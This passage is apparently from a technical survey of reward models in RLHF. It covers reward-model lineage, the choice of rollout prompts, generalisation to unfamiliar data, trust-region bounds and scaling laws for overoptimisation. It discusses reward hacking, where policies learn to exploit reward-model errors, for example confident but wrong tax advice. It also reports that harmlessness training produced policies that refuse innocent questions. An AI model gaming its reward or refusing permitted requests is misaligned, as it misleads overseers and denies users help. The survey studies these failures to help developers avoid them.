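Reward models also inherit preferences from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". When the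 researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, which still did not close the gap between Qwen and either of them.

This is a good reason to check a downloaded reward model's values before using it on a policy from another family. But it can't explain the *RewardBench 2* result, because Tulu and Llama Instruct had the same pretraining. Christian and colleagues did not train any policies, so they did not show how much of the bias a policy would pick up.

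Low reward variance fits the results better. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model that separates one policy's answers widely may hardly separate another's. If the Llama-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores, they would do well at best-of-16 but give the policy little signal to learn from. The policies did end up close to where they started. The gap persisted when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, which should have helped a policy held back in this way, but they cut the coefficient by only about a third.

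The other serious possibility is that the Llama-based reward models were reliable at first but gave inaccurate scores to the unfamiliar answers that the policy learned to write. That would also explain why they did well at best-of-16 and badly in PPO. It doesn't explain why a Tulu-based reward model trained on the same pairs would do better.

The experiment's published results give each policy's final score but not its reward variance or KL divergence, so readers can't tell whether the policies stalled or whether gains on some answers cancelled losses on others. Developers who see the same pattern in their own runs can find out by tracking both measures and having people judge some rollouts from the middle of training.

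The researchers attribute the weaker policies from the two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data to prompts that differed from the rollout prompts. A simpler explanation is that these reward models were probably just worse at scoring responses on these tasks, since they also did poorly at best-of-16. On the benchmark's factuality questions, the best Tulu-based reward model trained on Skywork data scored 62.9, against 74.3 for the best one trained on the Tulu mix. The Skywork mix is also less than a third the size of the Tulu mix. Any of these differences could account for a loss of one to three points.

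The finding about lineage is based on one policy, one training algorithm and three reward models from another lineage. The experiment required a shared tokenizer, which excluded reward models built on Qwen or Gemma, so it did not test the kind of mismatch that many developers would face.

### Evidence from other policies

*RewardBench 2* advises using a reward model that shares the policy's lineage, because results can otherwise degrade significantly. Later experiments have not tested this rule directly. Shang and colleagues trained Llama, OLMo and Qwen policies with the same 13 reward models, so many of their pairs must have been mismatched, but they did not compare these with matched pairs. A strict version of the rule would be too strong, because even the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* produced small gains.

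*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports larger gains from a reward model called POLAR-7B, which is pretrained to tell the outputs of different policies apart before it sees any labelled preferences. PPO with this reward model improved a Llama 3.1 policy by an average of 9.0% across 20 benchmarks. The resulting policy was also 6.7% better than one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. This comparison did not include a same-lineage reward model either, but the result makes it hard to argue that a separately built reward model must fail.

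Evidence also suggests that the preference data can matter more than the base model. *PoEM* (2026) examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard with a score of 84.1. Its developers had also trained five smaller reward models on the same preference data, some built on Llama 3.2 and some on Qwen3. A weighted sum of those five models' scores explained 87% of the variation in the large model's scores among answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups together explained only 55%.

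The policies followed a similar pattern. A combination of the policies trained on the five smaller reward models achieved all of the reward gain of the policy trained on the large one, while a combination based on the other nine achieved 60% of it. The five smaller reward models shared a developer and a training procedure as well as data, so the data may not fully explain the difference.

This is hard to reconcile with *RewardBench 2*, where changing the base model while keeping the same data made results worse. Both findings may be right, because two reward models can agree on most of the variation and still differ on a few kinds of answer, and training can magnify those differences.

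Sharing a lineage with the policy is not enough to make a reward model good. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained creative-writing policies with online DPO, using judges from the same Qwen3 family as the policies. Each judge read two stories and named the better one. A larger Qwen3 model, trained on story rankings from Reddit votes, served as the gold reward model.

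A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak Elo rating of 961 when a judge of the same size had been trained on preferences, and 476 when the judge had not. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means winning about 94% of comparisons. The judge and the policy came from the same model in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the judge's training.

The most accurate judges in this experiment wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but judges that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In the 4-billion-parameter case, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 for an untrained reasoning judge at the same point. The gold reward model also answered directly and was trained by the same method as the winning judges, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. A limited follow-up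 with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, the policy's decline under the reasoning judge suggests that using a judge from the same lineage as the policy does not prevent overoptimisation.

### Judging a reward model by the policy it produces

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when an existing reward model is worth reusing. It considers a developer with several imperfect reward models who wants to collect as few new human comparisons as possible. Each reward model yields a policy that can supply answers for people to compare. These comparisons are most useful if they include the sort of answers the best possible policy would write.

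A quantity called the coverage coefficient measures this. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy under the true reward and the KL penalty. The coverage coefficient of another policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi^* \| \pi)$$

This is the same measure of distance as in the error bound, now applied to a candidate policy and the best one. A value of 1 means that the two policies are identical. The value is large if the best policy often writes answers that $\pi$ almost never writes.

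Their main lemma connects coverage to quality. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, and let rewards lie between 0 and $R$. For the policies they consider,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi) \le 1 + \kappa\,\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(z-1)^2}{z - 1 - \ln z}, \quad z = e^{2R/\beta}$$

A policy that comes close to the best value of $J$ must therefore cover the best policy's answers reasonably well. This holds only because of the KL penalty. Without it, two policies could earn almost equal rewards while each always gave a single, different answer.

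So a reward model is worth reusing if it leads to a good policy, even if its scores differ a lot from the true reward. Where the model came from would matter only through its effect on that policy. The theory also suggests training another candidate policy offline on the comparisons collected so far, and switching to it once it beats the policies from the reused reward models.

The lemma's numerical guarantee is nearly useless at realistic penalties. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, $\kappa$ is about 9.3, so a policy within 0.1 of the best has a coverage coefficient below 2. With $\beta = 0.05$, as in the *RewardBench 2* runs, $\kappa$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, so even a policy within 0.001 of the best can still have a coefficient in the quadrillions. The experiments are also small and cover only summarisation with T5 models.

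The practical version of the method is still sensible. It chooses among candidate policies by how often each one's answers beat those of the policy in training, which takes far fewer samples than estimating $J$. A developer can do something similar by running a short trial with each reward model and asking people to compare the results. In *RewardBench 2*, such a trial would probably have exposed the problem that did not show up in either the benchmark or best-of-16.

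### Download, retrain or fine-tune

*RewardBench 2* recommends that developers "take the recipe" of a strong reward model instead of its checkpoint, applying its preference data and training settings to their own fine-tuned model. Using the same recipe on Tulu instead of Llama Instruct lowered the reward model's benchmark score by about five points but raised the trained policy's score by about five. Combining the two data mixes gave a higher average benchmark score than either alone for every base model tested with all three options, and including the Tulu mix also covered the rollout prompts. Two passes through the data sometimes helped, although many developers stop at one.

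Retraining requires the original data, which not every developer publishes. The new reward model is also limited by your own model, because it inherits that model's abilities as well as its preferences. With both data mixes, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on the benchmark's maths questions, against 57.9 for one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT. If your policy cannot spot a subtle error, a reward model built from it will probably miss the error too. Using a larger model from the same family may help. Raychev and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter policy kept benefiting from direct-answer judges larger than itself.

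Downloading a published reward model is the natural choice for best-of-N. It is also reasonable for training if the policy lacks a skill that the reward model has, and it is the only choice if the data is private and there is no budget for new labels. If the policy and reward model use different tokenizers, the training code must decode each rollout into text before scoring it.

The remaining option is to download a reward model and fine-tune it on the policy's own answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Flip Side of RLHF* with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B and two Qwen policies. Their method, SAVE, adds an output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. The reward model learns to raise its scores for answers clearly above this average and lower them for answers clearly below it. SAVE leaves out answers near the average at first. It needs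 no new human labels.

The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-5.2 on AlpacaEval 2, and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Policy and test | Before GRPO | Downloaded reward model, unchanged | After updating the reward model with SAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.4% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
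| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 50.0% | 51.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 31.9% | 30.2% | 33.9% |

The unchanged download gave small gains on three of the four measures and a loss on the other, roughly as *RewardBench 2* suggests for a mismatched pair. The updated reward model did better on all four, even though its average accuracy on six benchmarks had risen by at most 1.3 points. Its benefit to the policy was again much larger than the benchmarks suggested.

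These results call for caution because they depend on ratings from GPT-4.1-mini, which rated a 4-billion-parameter model level with GPT-5.2 before any training. SAVE also adds no outside information about what people want. It trains the reward model on its own judgments, so a systematic bias, such as favoring confident answers, could grow stronger. The method is also sensitive to details. Replacing the learned average with the plain average of the sampled answers lowered the reward model's benchmark accuracy from 76% to 69%. Fresh human comparisons of the policy's answers would cost more, but they could correct a bias that self-training cannot detect.

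If the data is available, the better default for PPO is to use the downloaded reward model's recipe to train one from your own model, though the evidence for this comes largely from one experiment. A cautious developer would run short trials with each reward model, using the same rollout prompts, and compare the two policies at similar KL divergence. The comparison should include prompts where a bad answer could do serious harm.

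## Choosing the prompts for policy rollouts

Once a reward model has been trained on labelled comparisons, training a policy against it requires only prompts. Developers can collect those prompts from user logs, exam papers or public sets of coding questions, so they can easily include whole domains that the comparisons didn't cover. The reward model still scores every answer in those domains, and the training code uses those scores like any others.

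Suppose a reward model is trained on comparisons of everyday chat responses, and the developers then add thousands of tax questions to the rollout prompts. The policy's answers may be polite, clear and well organised, much like the responses in the training comparisons. But telling a correct answer from a wrong one takes knowledge of tax law, which the chat comparisons did not test. The reward model will probably give high scores to the qualities that won in chat, such as detail and confidence, so the policy learns to give detailed, confident tax advice whether or not it is correct.

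*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) points out that an ordinary reward model has no way to indicate that a score is unreliable. In its example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip, and the reward model gives 20.0 to a strange answer and 8.0 to a helpful one.

The prompt factor in the earlier error bound grows as a domain becomes rarer among the labelled prompts. If those prompts include no tax questions, for example, the factor is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee. The reward model's scores on tax questions may still be accurate, because reward models generalise, but they are extrapolations.

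### Using the reward model's own prompts

The simplest precaution is to take rollout prompts from the reward model's preference data. *Nemotron-Cascade* did this after finding that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made policy training unstable or caused it to collapse. Its reward model was trained on 82,000 preference pairs, about 46,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human preferences, and the rest generated in-house.

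They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, because later training stages could check those answers automatically. In an early experiment that kept the maths prompts, the policy scored 2% lower on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems. The reward model's unfamiliarity with maths probably doesn't fully explain the drop, since HelpSteer3 includes comparisons in science, maths and code. Even a reward model trained on plenty of maths can be less accurate than an answer key.

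The policy still got better at maths and code without these prompts. Training on the remaining prompts made its answers less repetitive and wordy, which also helped it to reason within a limited length. The main exception was IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. The developers attribute the lower score partly to the overlap between their rollout prompts and IFEval's. On similar prompts, the reward model had given more weight to qualities that people like than to strict obedience to the instructions.

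This is useful testimony from people who trained strong models, but not a controlled experiment. They give no figures for the collapses, and a 2% change on 30 problems is small. Mismatched prompts are also not always so damaging. In *RewardBench 2*, policies trained with the Skywork-only reward models still improved on the starting policy, even though the Skywork prompts differed from the rollout prompts.

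A larger reward model may make training more stable. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and their RewardBench scores rose with size from 92.0 to 95.2. It then used reward models from this range to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best style-adjusted results on Arena-Hard and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25 than the smallest. Coding results differed by less than 1%. The smaller reward models gave noisier scores and needed extra measures, such as a KL penalty, to keep training stable. But the comparison did not vary the source of the prompts, so it does not show that a large reward model makes unfamiliar prompts safe.

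*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) matched the prompts to the reward model again. Its rollout prompts came from HelpSteer3, a subset of Chatbot Arena conversations and a set of synthetic safety prompts. It followed the recipe of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which trained a generative reward model on data from the same three sources. This time RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. The first team had predicted that a large generative reward model would help with this. However, the reward model may not be the only cause, because the new recipe also changed the order of the training stages and cut RLHF from about 800 steps to about 30.

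### The same prompts with a different reward model

HelpSteer3 prompts worked well in both Nemotron recipes but badly in *Rufus-Air*, which used a published reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. *Rufus-Air* considered three public preference datasets as sources of prompts. It first removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise broken answers, then scored the remaining answers with the reward model.

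| Source of prompts | Examples kept | Average score, chosen answers | Average score, rejected answers | Gap | Average length of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 of 84,402 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 1,055 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 of 38,459 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 439 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 of 112,052 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 79 tokens |

Reward scores for different prompts have no common zero, so the negative scores for HH-RLHF do not make it a bad source. The score gaps look more informative, and they favour HelpSteer3. Yet when the developers trained on HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the dataset's broad, complex instructions were too hard for the reward model to judge consistently.

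No one could have predicted this from the table, because it describes answers that other models wrote. By this stage the policy was a 106-billion-parameter model that had gone through seven rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its answers to a complex request were probably much closer in quality to one another than a typical pair of chosen and rejected answers in the dataset, and so harder to rank.

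The reward model was not obviously weak. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the models in this family were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and the best 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* used a 235-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer3 itself. Its size or its training could explain why the same prompts caused no trouble there. Either way, it makes little sense to call a prompt set good or bad without naming the reward model that will score the answers.

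*Rufus-Air* also rejected prompts with complicated constraints and prompts for agents that use tools, because the reward model was unreliable at checking whether an answer met all the requirements. The simpler conversations in HH-RLHF worked only after filtering, and training on the unfiltered set noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. This is slightly odd, since the filter screened for broken answers and training used only the prompts, but perhaps prompts with broken answers are often broken too.

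The final run used the filtered HH-RLHF prompts and penalized long answers. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, judged by another language model, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other tests the developers tracked during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The policy improved on difficult requests after training on short, everyday conversations, which suggests that rollout prompts don't need to resemble the final test closely.

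It is less clear whether the round was safe, because the main results include no test of harmfulness, even though one aim of this stage was to make answers less harmful. HH-RLHF needs careful use because heavy training for harmlessness on it has produced policies that refuse innocent questions. The reports of failed prompt sets describe the damage but give no scores to show how large it was.

### Aiming prompts at a particular skill

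Developers sometimes choose prompts to improve one skill, but those prompts may not suit the reward model. Ivison and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a 13-billion-parameter policy and four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one reward model was trained only on UltraFeedback and the other on a larger mix of datasets.

The policy was first trained on UltraFeedback prompts. Maths and coding prompts then replaced some of these, keeping the total at about 60,000. GSM tests school-level maths, while the policy averages cover a wider set of tests.

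| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | Policy average, UltraFeedback prompts | Policy average, mixed prompts | GSM, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

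Before training, the policy averaged 56.8. With UltraFeedback prompts, all four reward models produced policies that averaged between 61.6 and 62.8, although their RewardBench scores were up to 19 points apart. Adding maths and coding prompts lowered every average slightly and did not consistently help with maths or code. The researchers suggest that UltraFeedback was already varied enough.

More targeted prompts helped in one case. Each policy trained on 20,000 prompts from one of three sources: GSM's own training questions, maths questions from various datasets, or UltraFeedback. With GSM's training questions and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best policy reached 62% on GSM, 16 points above its starting score. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, the policy did worse on either set of maths prompts than on UltraFeedback prompts. The 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback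 reward model also performed poorly on the mixed maths prompts. Prompts that match the target skill are useful only if the reward model can score the answers accurately, and a larger one is more likely to do so.

Training on the mixed prompts lowered the performance of a different policy, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3. Its average score was 61.3 before training, 65.8 after training on UltraFeedback prompts, and 58.9 after training on the mixed set. Its reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, its truthfulness score from 72.8 to 62.4, and its coding score from 55.0 to 48.2. Reasoning and coding declined even though the mixed set contained extra maths and coding prompts meant to improve them.

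The 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model scored the answers in both Llama 3 runs. With the 13-billion-parameter policy, the same reward model and mix of prompts had lowered the average by only 0.4 points, so unfamiliar prompts alone cannot explain the collapse. The Llama 3 policy may have written answers that the reward model scored inaccurately, or the run may have been unstable. It is impossible to tell which from one run with no diagnosis. The collapse is still a good reason to repeat a short trial whenever the policy changes, even if the prompts and the reward model stay the same.

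A policy can become less safe even when the rollout prompts match the reward model's training data. In another experiment by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model's training pairs and the rollout prompts came from the same set of Chatbot Arena conversations. The policy's safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4, and its overall average fell from 56.8 to 55.9. They suspect that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, the reward model may have predicted the volunteers' choices well. Matching the prompts reduces how far the reward model has to extrapolate, but it cannot correct preferences that conflict with what the developers want.

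### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

A new kind of prompt usually brings a new kind of answer, so it is hard to tell which one causes the reward model's errors. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the two with machine translation. They took English posts, each with a pair of English summaries, and translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. A small reward model trained on the English data then ranked the summaries.

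| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the answers lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2.0. The smaller drop does not show that unfamiliar prompts are nearly harmless. In a second test, the researchers replaced, inserted or deleted words at random, and accuracy fell less than they had expected even when the prompts were completely random. If a reward model can still pick the "better" summary of gibberish, it is probably judging the summary largely without using the prompt.

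In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe reward models with the same weakness. These models rely on cues such as length and an agreeable tone, which have little to do with the prompt. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the prompt's intent from an answer, and used its errors to steer reward-model training towards answers that fit the prompt. This raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. *Nemotron-Cascade* may have gained something similar from its generated pairs. To make a bad answer, its developers had a strong model respond to a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. The answer was fluent but did not properly address the original prompt, so the reward model had to take that prompt into account to reject it.

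The translation experiment also holds the answers fixed, whereas in real training new prompts change what the policy writes. Adding tax questions, for example, makes it write answers about tax. The last row of the table is therefore a better guide than the second to how much harm new prompts do. But results from one small reward model and one summarisation dataset cannot establish how large that harm would be with other models and data.

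LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the reward model's two scores for a pair, using

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_\theta(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_2)}\big)$$

A high $S$ is supposed to indicate unfamiliar material, and $S$ is high when both answers score low. In a random pair of one familiar and one translated example, $S$ is higher for the translated one 73% of the time when only the answers are translated, but only 63% of the time when only the prompts are, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a constant to both scores also changes $S$ without changing the training loss, so minimizing that loss does not ensure that $S$ reliably indicates unfamiliar material.

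*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) measures how well reward models generalize from one real dataset to another. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary reward models built on Gemma-2B.

| Training data | Tested on Chatbot Arena | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74.1% | 66.2% | 54.2% | 58.7% |
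| UltraFeedback | 74.4% | 77.7% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4% | 63.9% | 70.4% | 55.2% |

The reward model trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Chatbot Arena as the one trained on Arena, so a different source of prompts is not always a problem. On HH-RLHF, however, it scored only 58.0%, compared with 70.4% for the reward model trained on that dataset. The prompts, the answers and the judges' standards all differ between these datasets, so the drop has no single cause. But a developer who reused the UltraFeedback reward model for HH-RLHF prompts would be training on rankings not much more accurate than chance.

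The study mainly examined the implicit reward model that DPO produces. After DPO training, $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ can serve as a score without training a separate reward model. On familiar data, this score was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model. On unfamiliar data, it was 3 points less accurate on average and up to 7 points less accurate. It also did worse in controlled tests that changed only the prompts or only the answers.

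The difference also affected the policy. The researchers ran two rounds of online DPO on prompts that the reward models had not been trained on. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. Both policies improved, so new prompts do not always cause the collapses that *Nemotron-Cascade* reports. But two rounds with a small policy may have been too little training for serious problems to develop.

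### Sorting prompts by domain

The evidence does not support a blanket rule to use only familiar prompts. It makes more sense to find out where the reward model is reliable and to treat each domain separately. Developers can do this before training:

1. Sort the candidate prompts into domains that need different knowledge or standards, such as everyday advice, poetry and tax. A language model can do most of the sorting, with a person checking a sample. Remove broken and duplicate prompts.
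2. Sample answers from the current policy, and run the 400-pair accuracy test described earlier separately in each domain. Use an answer key where one exists.
3. Elsewhere, have two people independently label at least some of the pairs in each domain, to see how often they agree.

The agreement rate makes it possible to correct for labelling mistakes. If two annotators agree on a share $A$ of pairs, and their mistakes are independent and equally common, a measured accuracy of $m$ corresponds to a true accuracy of

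$$a = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{m - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{2A-1}}$$

Here is how the results might look for an imaginary set of prompts:

| Domain | Share of prompts | Annotators agree | Measured accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 40% | 80% | 74% | 81% | Keep |
| Poetry | 25% | 61% | 58% | 67% | Keep |
| Maths problems | 20% | Answer key | 66% | 66% | Send to an automatic checker |
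| Tax questions | 10% | 82% | 53% | 54% | Label more |
| Dream interpretation | 5% | 70% | 51% | 52% | Drop |

The reward model's measured accuracy averages 65%, but in two domains it is close to guessing. Poetry and tax have similar measured accuracies, but people often disagree about poems, so the reward model is better at judging poetry than its measured accuracy suggests. Correcting for this disagreement also magnifies sampling error. With 400 pairs, the correction raises the margin of error for poetry from about 5 points to 10.

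No fixed level of accuracy is safe, so the corrected figure alone is not enough to decide whether to keep a domain. It is also worth reading the reward model's worst mistakes there and checking that its scores distinguish between the policy's answers.

Where a program can check the answers, it is usually better to use the program than a reward model. Training with these checks is a separate stage and needs its own selection of prompts. *Rufus-Air* removed prompts that the policy already solved and, in most stages, those it never solved, because they give no signal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* discarded coding problems that another strong model solved in all eight attempts, leaving only 3,500. *Nemotron-Cascade* runs RLHF before these stages because it shortens answers, which makes the later stages more efficient, while *Rufus-Air* runs RLHF last to limit how long the policy trains on a reward that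 it can exploit.

Tax questions matter to users, and there is no simple way to check the answers automatically, so they justify the cost of more labels. The new comparisons should use the policy's own answers, and the annotators need to know enough about tax to spot mistakes that are stated confidently. The developers should leave tax prompts out of the rollouts until the retrained reward model does clearly better on new ones.

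Training can change the policy's answers in a domain even when that domain's prompts are dropped, because all prompts share the same weights. Such changes hardly matter for questions about dreams, but questions about drug overdoses still belong in every comparison of the old and new policies, even if the reward model scores the answers too inaccurately for use in training.

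## Limiting how far one round of training moves the policy

During a round of training, the policy's answers look less and less like those the reward model learned from, so developers limit how far a round can move the policy. Reinforcement learning theory includes proofs that small enough steps never make a policy worse, but the best-known ones assume that the reward being maximised is the true one.

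### What small steps guarantee

In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) start with an old policy $\pi$ and a candidate $\pi'$ that seems better. Switching to the candidate outright can backfire, so their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes the two:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'$$

For a language model, each action is a token, and the state is the prompt plus the answer so far. A token's advantage is how much more reward it leads to than the old policy's average choice. Let $\mathbb{A}$ be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ the largest size, positive or negative, of its average advantage in any single state. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The improvement is then at least

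$$V(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

The subtracted term is needed because $\mathbb{A}$ is computed on the old policy's partial answers, and the new policy will write different ones. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees a gain of $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mathbb{A} = 0.1$, the candidate's weight $\alpha$ is only 0.00025, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

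Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extend the result from mixtures to any new policy:

$$V(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

$L_\pi(\pi')$ estimates the new policy's reward as if it visited the same states as the old one, and $\varepsilon$ is now the largest advantage of any single action. If the advantages are exact, choosing the policy that maximises the right-hand side at every step gives a sequence of policies that never gets worse. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the coefficient on the KL divergence is 39,600, so the steps would be tiny. The practical algorithm replaces this penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence of each step. PPO's clipping is a simpler version of the same idea, and *Generalized Proximal Policy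 Optimization* (2026) still starts from the 2015 bound for training language models.

In RLHF, the $V$ in both bounds is the average score $V_\theta$. The bounds can guarantee that the score does not fall, but the true reward changes by the gain in score minus the growth in error, and neither bound limits the error. If we treat a whole answer as a single action, there are no partial answers, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the subtracted term vanishes. Kakade and Langford's theorem then allows an immediate switch to any candidate with a higher average score, even one that writes only answers the reward model overrates.

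Kwa and colleagues distinguish two purposes of a KL limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it keeps the estimated advantages reliable. In RLHF, a penalty for moving away from the original model is meant to limit the damage from a wrong reward, and that purpose needs its own justification.

### Falling back on the old policy

A third approach asks for a guarantee against a particular baseline. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, learn from a fixed record of a baseline policy's actions and the rewards that followed. They require that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

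$$V(\pi) \ge V(\pi_{\text{baseline}}) - \zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is a small tolerated loss. Their method counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action, and it is free to improve only where there is enough data.

In one of their tests, a 5×5 grid with four possible moves, the theoretical threshold is about 8 million examples of every move in every position. The formula requires that many to rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss of more than a tenth of the maximum return. In practice they tune the threshold instead.

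This method relies on rewards observed in the true environment, and a reward model's scores cannot replace them. A long answer also hardly ever appears twice in a dataset, so a strict version of the method would copy the old policy almost everywhere. Changing the policy only where the data supports it is still a sound principle.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) brings a similar guarantee to RLHF. Its method trains a separate model to predict harm and releases a policy only if the policy passes a safety test on held-out data. If a learned model scores that test, though, the guarantee applies to that model's scores, not to harm itself.

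### How the true reward rises and falls

No theorem establishes how far a policy can safely move, so researchers measured it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. It labelled comparisons for training smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then scored the policies optimized against those models. Most experiments used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 series.

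As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimisation. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ measured from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then fitted new results for up to 60,000.

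Setting the derivative to zero gives each peak. For best-of-N, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and its height is $be^{a/b - 1}$.

Take reinforcement learning with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.12$, which are invented values. The gold score peaks at $d = 10.3$, or 106 nats, where it has risen by 1.24 standard deviations. At 425 nats the gain is down to 0.76, and by 786 nats it has gone. The shape is the same for any positive $a$ and $b$:

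| KL divergence compared with the peak | Gain kept, best-of-N | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| The same | 100% | 100% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping much too early therefore does less harm than stopping much too late, which is a good reason to be cautious when nobody knows where the peak is.

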